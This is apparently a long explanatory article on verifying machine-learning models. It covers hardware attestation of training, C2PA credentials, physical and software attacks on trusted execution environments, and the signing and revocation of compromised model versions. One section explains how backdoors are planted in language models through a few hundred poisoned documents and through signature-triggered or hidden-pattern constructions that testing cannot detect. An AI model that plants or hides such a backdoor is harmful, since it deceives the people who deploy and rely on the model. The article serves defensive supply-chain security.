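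Atlas gives developers far more freedom than AIBoMGen, because the hardware identifies the code they ran instead of preventing them from running their own. But users have to trust more parties, including Intel for the quotes and the log's operator for correct golden values. The prototype also doesn't attest what happens on the GPU, where most of the calculation in a large model takes place. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas hashes whole files, so if a training program reads a large dataset from disk in pieces, somebody controlling the disk could change the data after Atlas has hashed it.

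### C2PA credentials for models

Atlas writes its records in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that first developed signed histories for photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same format, called a Content Credential, to models and datasets. A credential lists a file's "ingredients" with a digest of each. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and each can have its own credential. The credential for a generated image can list the model that produced the image.

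Publishers can also attach hardware evidence about the machine and software that created the model. Without that evidence, the provenance claims in a C2PA credential, including the list of ingredients, are only as reliable as the publisher who made them.

C2PA presents credentials as a way to help prevent poisoning attacks, in which an attacker corrupts the data, software or weights. Credentials help against changes made after signing. But if an attacker added harmful examples to a dataset before its owner signed it, the credential would still be valid and would cover those examples too.

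### What property attestation costs

Property attestation means using hardware evidence to support a claim about a model or dataset, as in the 91% example. Chantasantitam and colleagues cover training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing and individual answers. They can also prove statements about a dataset, such as how its text lengths are distributed, without revealing the dataset.

Their main technical problem was the one they found in Atlas. Training programs read records from disk in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Their system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, together with the record's position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

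$$\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod p,$$

where $d_i$ is the record at position $i$ and $p$ is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the random reading order doesn't matter. Including the position reveals whether the operator has swapped one record for another.

The table gives some of their timings. In these runs, any operation that uses a dataset reads it from disk. The last column compares each run with the same run without the measurements.

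| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

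These percentages are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time. They report a headline figure of less than 11% for common operations, though two of their results slightly exceed it even when calculated this way. For a single prompt they report 66%, which means the user waits three times as long. All the runs took place inside a TEE, so none of the figures includes any slowdown from TDX itself.

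Most of the delay for a single prompt comes from hashing the model's 15 GB of weights, which took about 27 seconds. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu describes a faster method from the same research group. The TEE generates a signing key, proves once that the key belongs to the measured program, and then signs each answer with it. He reports an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17%.

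Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. They show mathematically that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing its inputs. But they are still very slow: according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, a single step in training VGG11, a small image model from 2014, takes about 15 minutes with such a proof. For large models, hardware attestation is currently more practical.

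It is still mostly a research method for model records. Google and Microsoft rent out machines with suitable processors and GPUs, but AIBoMGen, Atlas and Chantasantitam's system are all prototypes.

### Limits of hardware attestation

According to Duddu, property attestation assumes that the hardware manufacturer is a root of trust and that attestation keys do not leak. Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that these keys can leak.

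Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech developed an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. An attacker could also use stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, and fixing this would require changing the processor's hardware.

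The manufacturers had not promised protection against such attacks. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, because its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks. Chantasantitam et al. and Spoczynski et al. also exclude physical attacks. Chantasantitam et al. formally verified their protocol using Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. That result is useful, but it assumes that the hardware keeps its keys secret.

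Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about other customers, but much less so for model records, because the person making the claim may own the machine. A laboratory that wanted to lie about its training data could extract the attestation key from one of its own processors and use it to sign a quote for training that never happened. One processor would be enough, unless the hospital accepted quotes only from particular machines.

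*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way, and proposes that organisations endorse the machines they control. A quote from a large cloud provider's data centre would then be more trustworthy than one from the laboratory's basement. But the hospital would be relying on the cloud provider as well as on Intel, because the root of trust would include the provider's physical security.

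*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors, which physical security would not prevent. The attack recovers the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could make a machine appear to run up-to-date, trustworthy software when it does not.

Attestation is still useful. A publisher can lie in an ordinary signed record just by typing a false sentence, but to lie in an attested one it has to defeat a processor's defences and risk discovery. A hospital could reasonably treat an attestation quote as strong evidence if the publisher may be careless or mildly dishonest, and as weaker evidence if the publisher may be determined to lie and has its own hardware.

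### Backdoors in models with perfect records

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Someone can plant one by adding harmful examples to the training data. The laboratory then signs the model in good faith. The digest, list of datasets and test score are all correct, but the test doesn't reveal the backdoor because its questions don't contain the trigger.

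Planting a backdoor in a model may take very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model trained in the study, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and today's leading models are much larger, so the number may not hold for subtler attacks on those models. A dataset can contain many millions of documents, and its digest would not show that 250 of them were harmful.

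Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases careful testing can't find a backdoor before the hospital relies on the model. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist and the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker generates a key pair and builds the public key into the model. The altered model, $\tilde f$, treats one part of each input as a message $u$ and another part as a possible signature $s$:

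$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, u, s) \text{ accepts,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In an image, the signature could sit in tiny changes to the pixels that nobody would notice. A tester who found an input that triggered the backdoor would have forged a signature, which is infeasible by assumption. So for every efficient test $T$, the difference

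$$\left| \Pr[T \text{ accepts } f] - \Pr[T \text{ accepts } \tilde f] \right|$$

is too small to be of use. The attacker, who has the private key, can trigger the backdoor at will. A tester with access to the weights might notice the signature check inside the model, however, and the first result doesn't cover that case.

The second result holds even when the tester can read the weights and the training data, but it applies only to much simpler models. In one of them, called random Fourier features, the first layer is a fixed set of random numbers, and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker uses honest data and follows the training procedure exactly, except that the first layer's numbers come from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and that is closely related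 to the one behind several quantum-resistant encryption schemes.

The second result is more worrying for model records, because a provenance claim could correctly list the dataset and training program and the model would still have a backdoor. AIBoMGen or a TEE could block this attack by generating the random numbers itself instead of accepting them from the developer, but that would not protect against poisoned data.

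The two results rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. A signed property claim that "this model has no backdoor" therefore deserves much less confidence than a claim about a test score. Neither result shows that backdoors in large language models are impossible to find, and the second proof doesn't extend to those models because all their layers are trained. The theorems also concern detection, so they leave open defences that weaken a backdoor without finding it, such as averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered inputs.

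### Which model answered?

Many users never have the model's files and instead send questions to a company's servers. The company may have published a correctly signed record for its best model, but a user can't tell from that record whether that model produced the answer they received. The company could have switched to a cheaper model or a quantized copy to save money.

Hardware attestation can close much of this gap. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, the quote for an answer contains the digests of the question, the model, the tokenizer and the answer. The user can't hash a secret model's weights to check its digest, so the digest means little until it also appears in another quote. If the laboratory has an attested test result for the model with digest D, and the hospital receives an answer whose quote also contains D, the hospital can tell without seeing the weights that the model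 that answered is the one that scored 91%.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a common format for this kind of evidence. Sharif wrote that no production system at the time signed individual answers in a way that linked them to a model version and its training data. His design is a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the installation on a server and each answer. Each record contains the digest of the previous one.

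The signature on an answer covers the digests of the question, the answer and the weights, together with the time and a number that the server uses only once. The user's program fetches the public key from the company's website, verifies the signature, and checks that the answer is no more than five minutes old and that the number is new. The company could not later deny having given that answer to that question, which would be valuable in a dispute over, say, medical advice.

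The signatures give much weaker protection against a dishonest company. Sharif lists the silent replacement of a model among the threats, but the company holds all the keys, so it could run the cheaper model and include the expensive one's digest when it signs the answers. The installation record has a field for a hardware quote, which could prevent this, but only if the quote covered the key that signs the answers and the attested program hashed the weights it had actually loaded. The draft doesn't state either condition, and neither of its two checking procedures examines the quote. In the basic procedure, even comparing the weights' digest with known versions of the model is optional. That digest also doesn't cover the template or any hidden instructions.

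The proposal has little formal standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and its "Standards Track" label reflects only Sharif's intention. Such drafts are valid for at most six months. Sharif's is dated 31 March 2026, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. No newer version appears to have replaced it, so it is best treated as expired, although he could revive it by submitting a revision.

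A separate individual draft by Tsyrulnikov, dated July 2026 and valid until 6 January 2027 unless replaced sooner, defines signed receipts for single answers. It builds them on hardware attestation from the start, using either Intel TDX or Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. GPU attestation is out of scope, so for a large model that runs on GPUs, a receipt would not by itself prove what happened in the main part of the calculation.

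## What is revoked when a model is found to be compromised?

An issuer needs a way to withdraw any of the records described so far if it turns out to be wrong. On 20 June, the invented laboratory discovers that an attacker has used its signing account. Revocation is an authenticated statement that users must no longer rely on something, so the laboratory first has to decide what to revoke. It wants hospitals to reject the tampered version 1.1 but keep the sound version 1.0.

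### Six things an issuer can revoke

| What the issuer revokes | When this is the right choice | What else it invalidates |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | Someone has stolen the private key | Everything the key signed, unless the revocation has a start date |
| A certificate | The authority issued it to the wrong person, or someone has stolen the key | Every signature that depends on the certificate |
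| An identity's authority to sign | Someone has taken over the account, or its owner has left the laboratory | Every record that only this identity signed |
| One signature | The publisher signed the wrong files | Nothing |
| One attestation | A claim about the model is false | Decisions that depended on the claim |
| One model version, named by its digest | The model itself is harmful or faulty | Every signature on those files, whoever made it |

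A publisher may have several certificates for the same key. If someone steals the key, revoking one certificate leaves the others usable, so the authority has to revoke them all.

An identity has authority to sign only because verifiers' policies accept it. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, instructs users of its Granite models to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. If someone took over that address, IBM would have to get users to stop accepting it as a signer, which revoking a certificate would not do.

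Revoking one signature doesn't stop an attacker who still controls the signing account, because they can sign the same tampered files again and the new signature won't be on any revocation list. Revoking the version by its digest covers both signatures.

An attestation can be false even when the model is intact. If a laboratory recorded a test score of 81% as 91%, it should revoke the attestation and leave the model's signed manifest in place. A hospital that requires at least 85% would then stop using the model, but one without such a rule could keep using it.

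### Expiry, replacement and deletion

The issuing authority sets a certificate's expiry date in advance, so expiry is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. Software sometimes treats it as if it were. Unity's *Package signature validation unexpectedly return an invalid signature status*, a bug report about a tool for game developers, describes a program that rejected properly signed packages because their certificate had expired after signing. Sigstore certificates expire about ten minutes after they are issued, so a verifier with the same fault would reject every model signed with Sigstore once that time had passed.

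Replacing a version does not revoke it either. If the laboratory releases version 1.2, the signature on version 1.1 remains valid, and an attacker can offer the old version to someone who doesn't know about the new one. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) expects installation software to warn users before it replaces a newer version with an older one. His approach relies on the publisher having signed the version number. A bare list of file digests has no version number, so a model's signed statement would need to include one. Even then, a user can't tell from the warning whether the old version is dangerous. A hospital may have good reason to stay with a version it has spent months testing.

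Deleting a compromised model from a hub doesn't replace revocation, though it is the most tempting substitute because it takes one click. Notary, a project that develops signing tools for container images, explains why deletion falls short in a draft on withdrawing signatures. A user whose system downloads the files at every start has an outage without learning why. A user who copied them to an internal server notices nothing and keeps running them. An attacker who saved a copy can distribute it elsewhere with a signature that is still valid.

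Kjell and De Araujo (2025) pointed out in a conference talk that Sigstore's log, Rekor, can't remove even illegitimate entries, so the attacker's entry has to stay. This helps investigators, because the attacker can't remove it either.

### Sigstore's playbook for a stolen account

Sigstore designed its certificate authority so that certificates would not need to be revoked. The certificate used to sign version 1.1 expired on 12 June, minutes after the attacker obtained it, so revoking it on 20 June would achieve nothing. The signature remains valid, so the verifier's policy has to reject it.

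Sigstore's *Don't Panic* explains how an organisation can do this. In its example, a company runs container images on Amazon's cloud, and a program allows an image to run only if one of two named developers has signed it. An attacker takes over one developer's account and deploys a malicious image.

The company first removes the developer from the list of accepted signers, which blocks every image that only this account signed. It also shuts the account out of its other systems and takes the malicious image off the registry, ideally keeping an offline copy for the investigation. Next, it replaces whatever the attacker may have deployed. Rebuilding all the images is safest but can cause an outage, since good images signed only by the stolen account now fail the check too. Finally, it searches the log for everything the account signed, and the real owner identifies the genuine entries, which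 helps to date the takeover.

The company can then put the developer back on the list, with no stolen key to replace, because each signature had its own temporary key. But the checking program in the example looks only at who signed, not when, so restoring the developer would also make the malicious image acceptable again. To prevent this, the company has to put the image's digest on a blocklist. Sigstore recommends this when a single image is bad but the account is sound, and it's just as necessary here.

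A model publisher can skip the most expensive step, rebuilding the model, which would mean training it again. The publisher only needs to compare version 1.0 with a copy that the attacker could not reach and sign the same files under another identity.

Searching the log has become harder since Sigstore wrote the playbook. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version of the log has no search index, though a separate search service is planned. Until that service is available, a laboratory has to run a monitor or read through the entries.

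Sigstore calls it a myth that its design makes revocation harder. The claim is fair for the company in the example, which controls the signers, the policy and the checking program, and can change all three in an afternoon. It is less convincing for a publisher that doesn't control its users' systems. The laboratory can't edit a hospital's policy, so each hospital would have to remove the identity and block the digest itself. Sigstore partly concedes this, noting that it can ignore long revocation lists and offline checks only because the company controls the checking program.

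### AWS Signer and the Notary draft

Amazon's signing service, AWS Signer, keeps the revocation information itself. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* explains that a publisher can revoke either a single signature or a signing profile, which is a reusable identity under which it may have signed many things. If the publisher revokes the signature on a container image, the image fails validation when someone tries to deploy it. The service covers container images and program packages and has no special support for models, though revoking an image's signature would also apply to a model inside it.

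Unlike a change to a Sigstore policy, an AWS revocation is permanent. The publisher gives a signing profile's revocation a start time, which must be in the past. It can move that time earlier but never later. Suppose the laboratory hastily set the start time to 1 May, then learned a day later that the takeover happened on 9 June. Version 1.0, signed on 2 May, would stay revoked, and the laboratory would have to sign it again under a new profile. The restriction stops anyone from restoring a malicious file by moving the start time later. But someone who gained permission to revoke could do lasting damage by setting a very early start time.

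AWS keeps checking for revocation until six months after a signature expires, then relies on the expiry check to reject the signature. Sigstore has no comparable cut-off, so a blocklist entry for a model may have to stay in place for as long as anyone might try to load the files.

The Notary draft begins with the situations that a revocation system has to handle. There are four:

1. A publisher finds a critical flaw in something it has already signed.
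2. Someone steals a publisher's key.
3. A user copies an image to an internal registry, and the publisher revokes it afterwards.
4. A user runs an image on a network with no connection to the internet.

All four have counterparts for models. The third is particularly relevant because the hospital may well keep its model on an internal server. How news of a revocation reaches that server is a separate problem.

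For stolen keys, the draft recommends the certificate revocation lists that certificate authorities already publish. These lists identify revoked certificates by serial number, so they can't be used to revoke one image without affecting the publisher's other images. To revoke a single image, the draft proposes a new signed list of image digests. It uses digests instead of signatures because several parties may have signed the same image. Each image would include the address of its publisher's list so that software could find it.

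Users would choose whether a revoked image causes an error or only a warning. In the draft's example, the operators of an online service would rather get a warning and plan an update than shut it down at once. A machine that builds drivers for secure devices should stop. A hospital might want a warning for a minor fault in its triage model and an immediate stop for a backdoor.

The draft also considered the opposite approach, a signed list of the digests a publisher still trusts. Anything missing from the list would count as untrusted, and the publisher would revoke an image by removing its line. Notary decided against this, partly because the publisher would have to update the list for every new image and the list could grow large. These objections are weaker for models, because a laboratory that releases ten models a year would have a short list and update it rarely, while a company may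 build container images every day.

### Choosing the revocation date

The laboratory can withdraw version 1.1 without version 1.0 by giving the revocation a date. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives a simple rule for using one. He designed it for records of what AI agents do: when an agent calls an online service, the service signs a receipt and publishes it in a transparency log. If $k$ is the key that signed a receipt, the verifier rejects the receipt when

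$$k \text{ is on the revocation list} \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{log}} \ge t_{\text{revoked}}(k),$$

where $t_{\text{log}}$ is the time at which the log added the receipt. The rule ignores the date that the signer wrote in the receipt, because a thief with the key could write any date there.

The laboratory signs its models through an online account, with a new key each time, so the rule has to apply to the account instead of a key. The result depends entirely on the revocation time the laboratory announces.

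| Version | Time in the log | Revoked from 20 June (discovery) | Revoked from 9 June (takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, sound | 2 May | Accept | Accept |
| 1.1, tampered | 12 June | Accept | Reject |

An issuer would naturally use the date it discovered the theft as the revocation time, but this lets the tampered model pass. Figuera accepts that forged receipts will pass if the log added them between the theft and the revocation time. The issuer can close this gap by backdating the revocation to the time of the theft.

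In this example, the laboratory doesn't need to know when the theft happened, because any time after the signing on 2 May and up to the signing on 12 June gives the right result for both versions. Bachmeyer suggests recording the time of the last signature known to predate the compromise. The publisher then re-signs any later genuine releases with a new key.

When in doubt, the laboratory should choose an early date. A date that is too late lets hospitals accept a malicious model, while one that is too early makes them reject some legitimate versions until the laboratory signs them again, which takes seconds or minutes of computing. Rejecting legitimate versions does more harm at a hospital that can't install anything new for a week, but usually still less than accepting a malicious model.

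A stolen key never becomes trustworthy again, but a stolen account can. If the laboratory regains control on 22 June and signs version 1.2 on 25 June, Figuera's rule would reject version 1.2 as well. For accounts, the revocation needs an end as well as a start, so that verifiers reject only signatures with

$$t_{\text{takeover}} \le t_{\text{log}} < t_{\text{recovery}}.$$

Conventional software signing already uses backdated revocations. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-12* (2021) changed the rules for code-signing certificates so that the revocation date marks when a certificate first became invalid, even if that was before the authority published the notice. The certificate standard had a separate field for this, but verification software commonly ignored it and read the revocation date instead. The new rule also lets authorities correct the date later. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, similarly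 tells certificate authorities in its guidance to move the date back if they learn that the key was compromised earlier, and acknowledges that this departs from the standard's recommended practice.

A date is useful only if verifiers take it into account. On 31 March 2026, a malicious version of the Axios programming library ran inside the system that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably had not obtained the signing certificate, but it treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It planned to revoke the certificate only on 8 May, 38 days after the incident. Revoking it could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including the genuine ones.

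OpenAI could delay revocation because Mac applications normally need a second approval from Apple, called notarization. Apple stopped notarizing software signed with the old certificate, so new forgeries would have been blocked by default while older genuine apps kept working. This had much the same effect as a revocation date. In May, another attack exposed signing certificates for several platforms, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced the same arrangement, with revocation on 12 June. The company reported no misuse of the certificates in either case. Model publishers have no equivalent of notarization, so a laboratory in the same position would have to choose between leaving a forger able to sign and breaking its own releases, unless its users' software took the revocation date into account.

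### Is the rule new?

Figuera claims that, to his knowledge, no current transparency log or receipt system for AI agents bases revocation decisions on the log's time instead of the signer's. The claim may be correct if read narrowly, but most of the idea is older.

Bachmeyer had stated nearly the same rule on 16 January 2026, four and a half months before the date of Figuera's draft. Under his rule, a signature stays valid if an independent timestamp places it before the first compromise, and is invalid if the timestamp is later. He also wants users to be told when a valid signature comes from a key that its owner has since revoked. The only real difference is that Bachmeyer takes the time from a timestamping service, while Figuera takes it from a log. The Notary draft also lets a publisher state the time after which its key is untrusted.

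Sigstore already used the log's time to check for expired certificates, as Blauzvern noted in *First release of Timestamp Authority 0.1.0* (2022). Figuera therefore applies an existing source of time to an existing kind of revocation rule, which is a sensible but small step.

### Where the time comes from

As Figuera argues, a compromised signer can't backdate the moment when the log added an entry, but the log's operator can. His first version uses Rekor as its log, and Sigstore's *Timestamps* warns that Rekor version 1 takes the time from the server's own clock. The time is not part of the Merkle tree, so the operator could change it later without detection.

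In Rekor version 2, a separate timestamp authority provides the time instead of the log, so anyone applying Figuera's rule to a version 2 entry has to use that authority's timestamp. A signing tool described in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* attaches this timestamp automatically and stops if no timestamp authority is available.

Anyone can run a timestamp authority, including an attacker who sets its clock to 8 June. The verifier therefore needs its own list of trusted authorities, which become part of its root of trust.

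Software can also use the wrong time by mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) describes a flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript library, which in some cases trusted a log time that nothing in the signature file protected, so an attacker who supplied the file could write in any time. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55205* (2026) rates this flaw medium severity. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923* (2026), the Python library had a similar, low-severity flaw before version 3.6.0.

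Flaws like these would defeat Figuera's rule for a long-lived key, because a thief could date a forgery to the day before the theft. They would do less harm to the laboratory. The attacker there had to get a new certificate on 12 June, and the library checks that the claimed time falls within the certificate's ten minutes. The claimed time could therefore be wrong by minutes, but not by the three days needed to predate 9 June. To backdate further, the attacker would also have to compromise the certificate authority.

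The hospital can also check the order of events without relying on any clock. If it or a witness saved one of the log's signed tree heads on 8 June, an inclusion proof against that tree head shows that version 1.0 was logged before the takeover, and no such proof can exist for version 1.1.

### A poisoned model with a sound key

Suppose that the laboratory has dealt with the stolen account, but in July it discovers a backdoor in version 1.0 itself, which is a worse problem. Someone had planted harmful documents in the training data. Nobody stole a key or an account on 2 May. The signature is genuine, the log entry is correct, and the laboratory did release these files.

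Revoking the account from 1 May onwards would block version 1.0, but also every sound model the laboratory has signed since. Revoking only the signature of 2 May would protect hospitals that require the laboratory's signature, but not those that got the same files from a company that had added its own signature, as NVIDIA does with models it republishes. Only revoking the files by digest would cover every exact copy.

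The best digest for the laboratory to revoke is that of the weights file, which contains the backdoor. If it revokes only the root digest of the whole model, a distributor can change one line in the configuration file to give the folder a new root digest, leaving the backdoor in place. Revoking the digest of every file in the manifest would also block the tokenizer, which a sound version 1.2 may share.

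An attacker can evade the blocklist by changing a single byte of the weights, which gives the file a new digest. But the altered file no longer matches any manifest the laboratory signed, so a hospital that requires the laboratory's signature will reject it. The hospital needs both the blocklist and the signature check because they protect against different things. Quantized and fine-tuned copies are harder to deal with because they have their own digests and often other signers.

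The attestations about version 1.0 need separate treatment. It is still true that the model scored 91% on the test and that the laboratory trained it on dataset S. The laboratory should especially keep the attestation about training data, because it helps others find models trained on the same data. If the laboratory also signed a claim that it had screened the dataset and found it clean, it should withdraw that claim.

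### Signed revocation for models

Neither the OpenSSF format nor any large hub appears to have a signed revocation record for models. CoSAI's signing guide describes no revocation mechanism. The verification command in Sigstore's announcement of the signing software takes a model, a signature, an identity and a login provider, none of which would show that the publisher had withdrawn the model.

In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, said that for version 2 the group wants to put many attestations about a model into one file and also sign datasets and instructions for AI agents. He did not mention a record for withdrawing any of them. He raised revocation only as a burden that Sigstore spares publishers, who no longer have to worry about leaked keys. That benefits publishers but doesn't help with a poisoned model.

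Maruseac described a tool that could help with incident response. GUAC, another OpenSSF project, maps how software components depend on one another. Once publishers sign the provenance of their models and datasets, an organisation could mark a dataset as unfit for use, and GUAC would list the models trained on it. His example was outdated data, but the same search would work for poisoned data. The organisation could use the list to identify which of its models to withdraw, but GUAC would not notify anyone else of the withdrawals.

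The closest proposal for AI systems, Sharif's draft on signing a model's answers, covers only the revocation of keys. If a signing key is compromised, the company would publish a signed notice, and users would have to reject everything signed with that key. The draft sets no revocation date, so users would also have to reject genuine answers signed before the compromise, including any that a patient later needed as evidence.

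Publishers already have most of what they need to record that a model has been withdrawn. An in-toto statement can name the digest of a weights file and attach any claim to it, including that the publisher has withdrawn the file, with a reason, a date and the version to use instead. The publisher could sign and log this statement as it does its manifests. There is still no agreed format for these statements, and no verification software that looks for them and checks that they come from an accepted signer.

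The single file planned for attestations would be the wrong place to keep revocations. OpenSSF's initial proposal puts each signature on its own line, and Maruseac notes that somebody could delete a line. Deleting a test score does little harm, since the user only loses a favourable claim. But someone passing on a revoked model could delete the line that revokes it, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

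## How does a user learn of a revocation in time?

The laboratory can sign and publish its revocation of version 1.1 within minutes of discovering the takeover on 20 June, but the hospital's software still has to receive it. Although the software can verify a signature offline, the hospital's files can't prove that no revocation exists. If no notice about version 1.1 has arrived, the hospital can't tell whether the laboratory hasn't issued one or an attacker is blocking it.

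To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs a recent signed statement that covers sound versions as well as revoked ones. Suppose it has a complete list of revoked versions that the laboratory signed at 8:00 this morning, and version 1.1 isn't on it. This shows that the laboratory had not revoked version 1.1 by 8:00, but it could have done so since. Freshness means how recently the issuer signed the information, and each way of delivering that information compromises on speed, privacy or availability. Engineers designed most of these methods for web certificates or digital credentials, not for models.

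### Revocation lists and online queries

A certificate revocation list (CRL) contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates, an issue date and a date by which the next list is due. The authority signs the list, so anyone can host a copy, and the list can stay available when the authority's own server is down. A browser that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which website its user is visiting.

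The main drawback of revocation lists is their size. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the certificate authorities that Firefox accepts publish about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB, and a browser can keep them current only by downloading them again. Authorities can reduce each download by splitting a list into parts.

The size of a revocation list would hardly matter for models. If a registry had to withdraw one file from 1% of the 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories in the scan described earlier, the digests of those files would take up about 1 MB, which software that downloads 14 GB of weights can easily download too.

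The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a query. The browser sends one certificate's serial number to the authority and gets back a short signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer can be very fresh, but authorities often sign answers in advance and reuse them for days.

OCSP seriously weakens privacy because each query shows the authority which website someone at a given internet address is visiting. Browsers usually send the query unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read it too. A hospital that made such queries about models would reveal which models it used and perhaps when it loaded them. Queries also slow connections. Mozilla found that a query delayed the secure connection by a median of 100 milliseconds.

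Availability was a worse problem, because browsers generally accepted a certificate if the authority didn't answer a query about whether it had been revoked. Otherwise, an outage at the authority would have made many websites unreachable. But an attacker in a position to impersonate a website could often block the query too, and the browser would then generally accept a revoked certificate.

A system that accepts by default when it can't reach the revocation server can still fail badly if the server is slow. In November 2020, an overloaded Apple server responded slowly to OCSP queries, and programs on many Macs hung when people tried to open them. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem, because macOS opened programs normally if it couldn't reach the server at all. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, counts the trouble OCSP caused Apple and its users among the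 protocol's failings.

With stapling, a website fetches a recent signed statement of its own certificate's status and sends it to each visitor, so visitors don't need to make a separate query. A model hub could similarly attach a recent status statement to every download, and the publisher would not learn who was checking. However, a dishonest hub could keep attaching an old "good" statement until it expired, and a hospital that loads its own copy of the model months later would need a newer statement.

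### What web authorities use now

The organisations that set the rules for web certificates have moved back to revocation lists. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory from March 2024. Google, Mozilla, Apple and 28 certificate authorities voted for it, and one certificate authority voted against.

Let's Encrypt, the largest authority by number of certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who asked about which website, but it could have done so by accident or under a court order. Aas also wanted to simplify the authority's systems, which handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at their peak.

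Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* warned that the change might affect some non-browser software. This software is a better comparison for models than browsers are, because people usually download models with command-line tools and scripts. Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog on web security, observed that many such tools don't check for revocation, because revoked certificates are rare and the consequences of accepting one are small. For models used in hospitals, it isn't safe to assume that compromises are rare or that their consequences are small.

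### Compressed sets

Firefox's CRLite system downloads a compressed set of all revoked web certificates and checks each certificate on the user's own computer, so nobody else learns which one it is checking. Mozilla switched it on for all desktop users in 2025, starting with Firefox 137.

CRLite achieves its small size by using two filters. Suppose there are 800 million current certificates, of which four million are revoked. The first number is invented, and the second is Mozilla's. The first filter flags every revoked certificate, but also flags one in 200 of the valid ones by chance. An ideal filter with that error rate needs about $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits for each revoked certificate. The second filter then uses about one bit for each flagged certificate to separate the four million revoked ones from roughly four million false alarms. The total is

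$$4 \times 10^6 \times 7.6 + 8 \times 10^6 \times 1 \approx 38 \times 10^6 \text{ bits} \approx 4.8 \text{ MB}.$$

A plain list of 32-byte digests would take 128 MB. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025), which introduced the data structure that Firefox uses, reported that the full set took 6.7 MB in late 2024 and that six-hourly updates averaged 26.8 kB. Firefox updates every 12 hours and downloads an average of about 300 kB of revocation data a day.

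Chrome instead sends its users a hand-picked selection of revocations. According to Mozilla, the selection contains about 35,000 of the four million revocations, in a 600 kB file. Mozilla argues that leaving out the rest is unsafe, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some of those probably concern stolen keys. Mozilla competes with Chrome, but its argument is sound. It is also a good reason for model publishers to state the reason for each revocation.

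To build the second filter, Mozilla needs a list of every valid certificate so that it can find the first filter's false alarms. Certificate Transparency logs supply that list. No equivalent exists for models, so a filter might wrongly flag a sound model that the filter's maker didn't know about. Model registries could solve this by logging every record, but a signed list of revocations would be simpler and small enough to distribute.

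### Short-lived certificates and endorsements

An issuer can also let its certificates expire so quickly that it doesn't need to revoke them. CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period Begins* defined a short-lived web certificate as one valid for at most ten days, or seven if issued on or after 15 March 2026. Certificate authorities don't have to revoke these certificates or include a link to revocation information in them. Someone who steals the key can therefore use it for several days, but can't extend that time by blocking network traffic.

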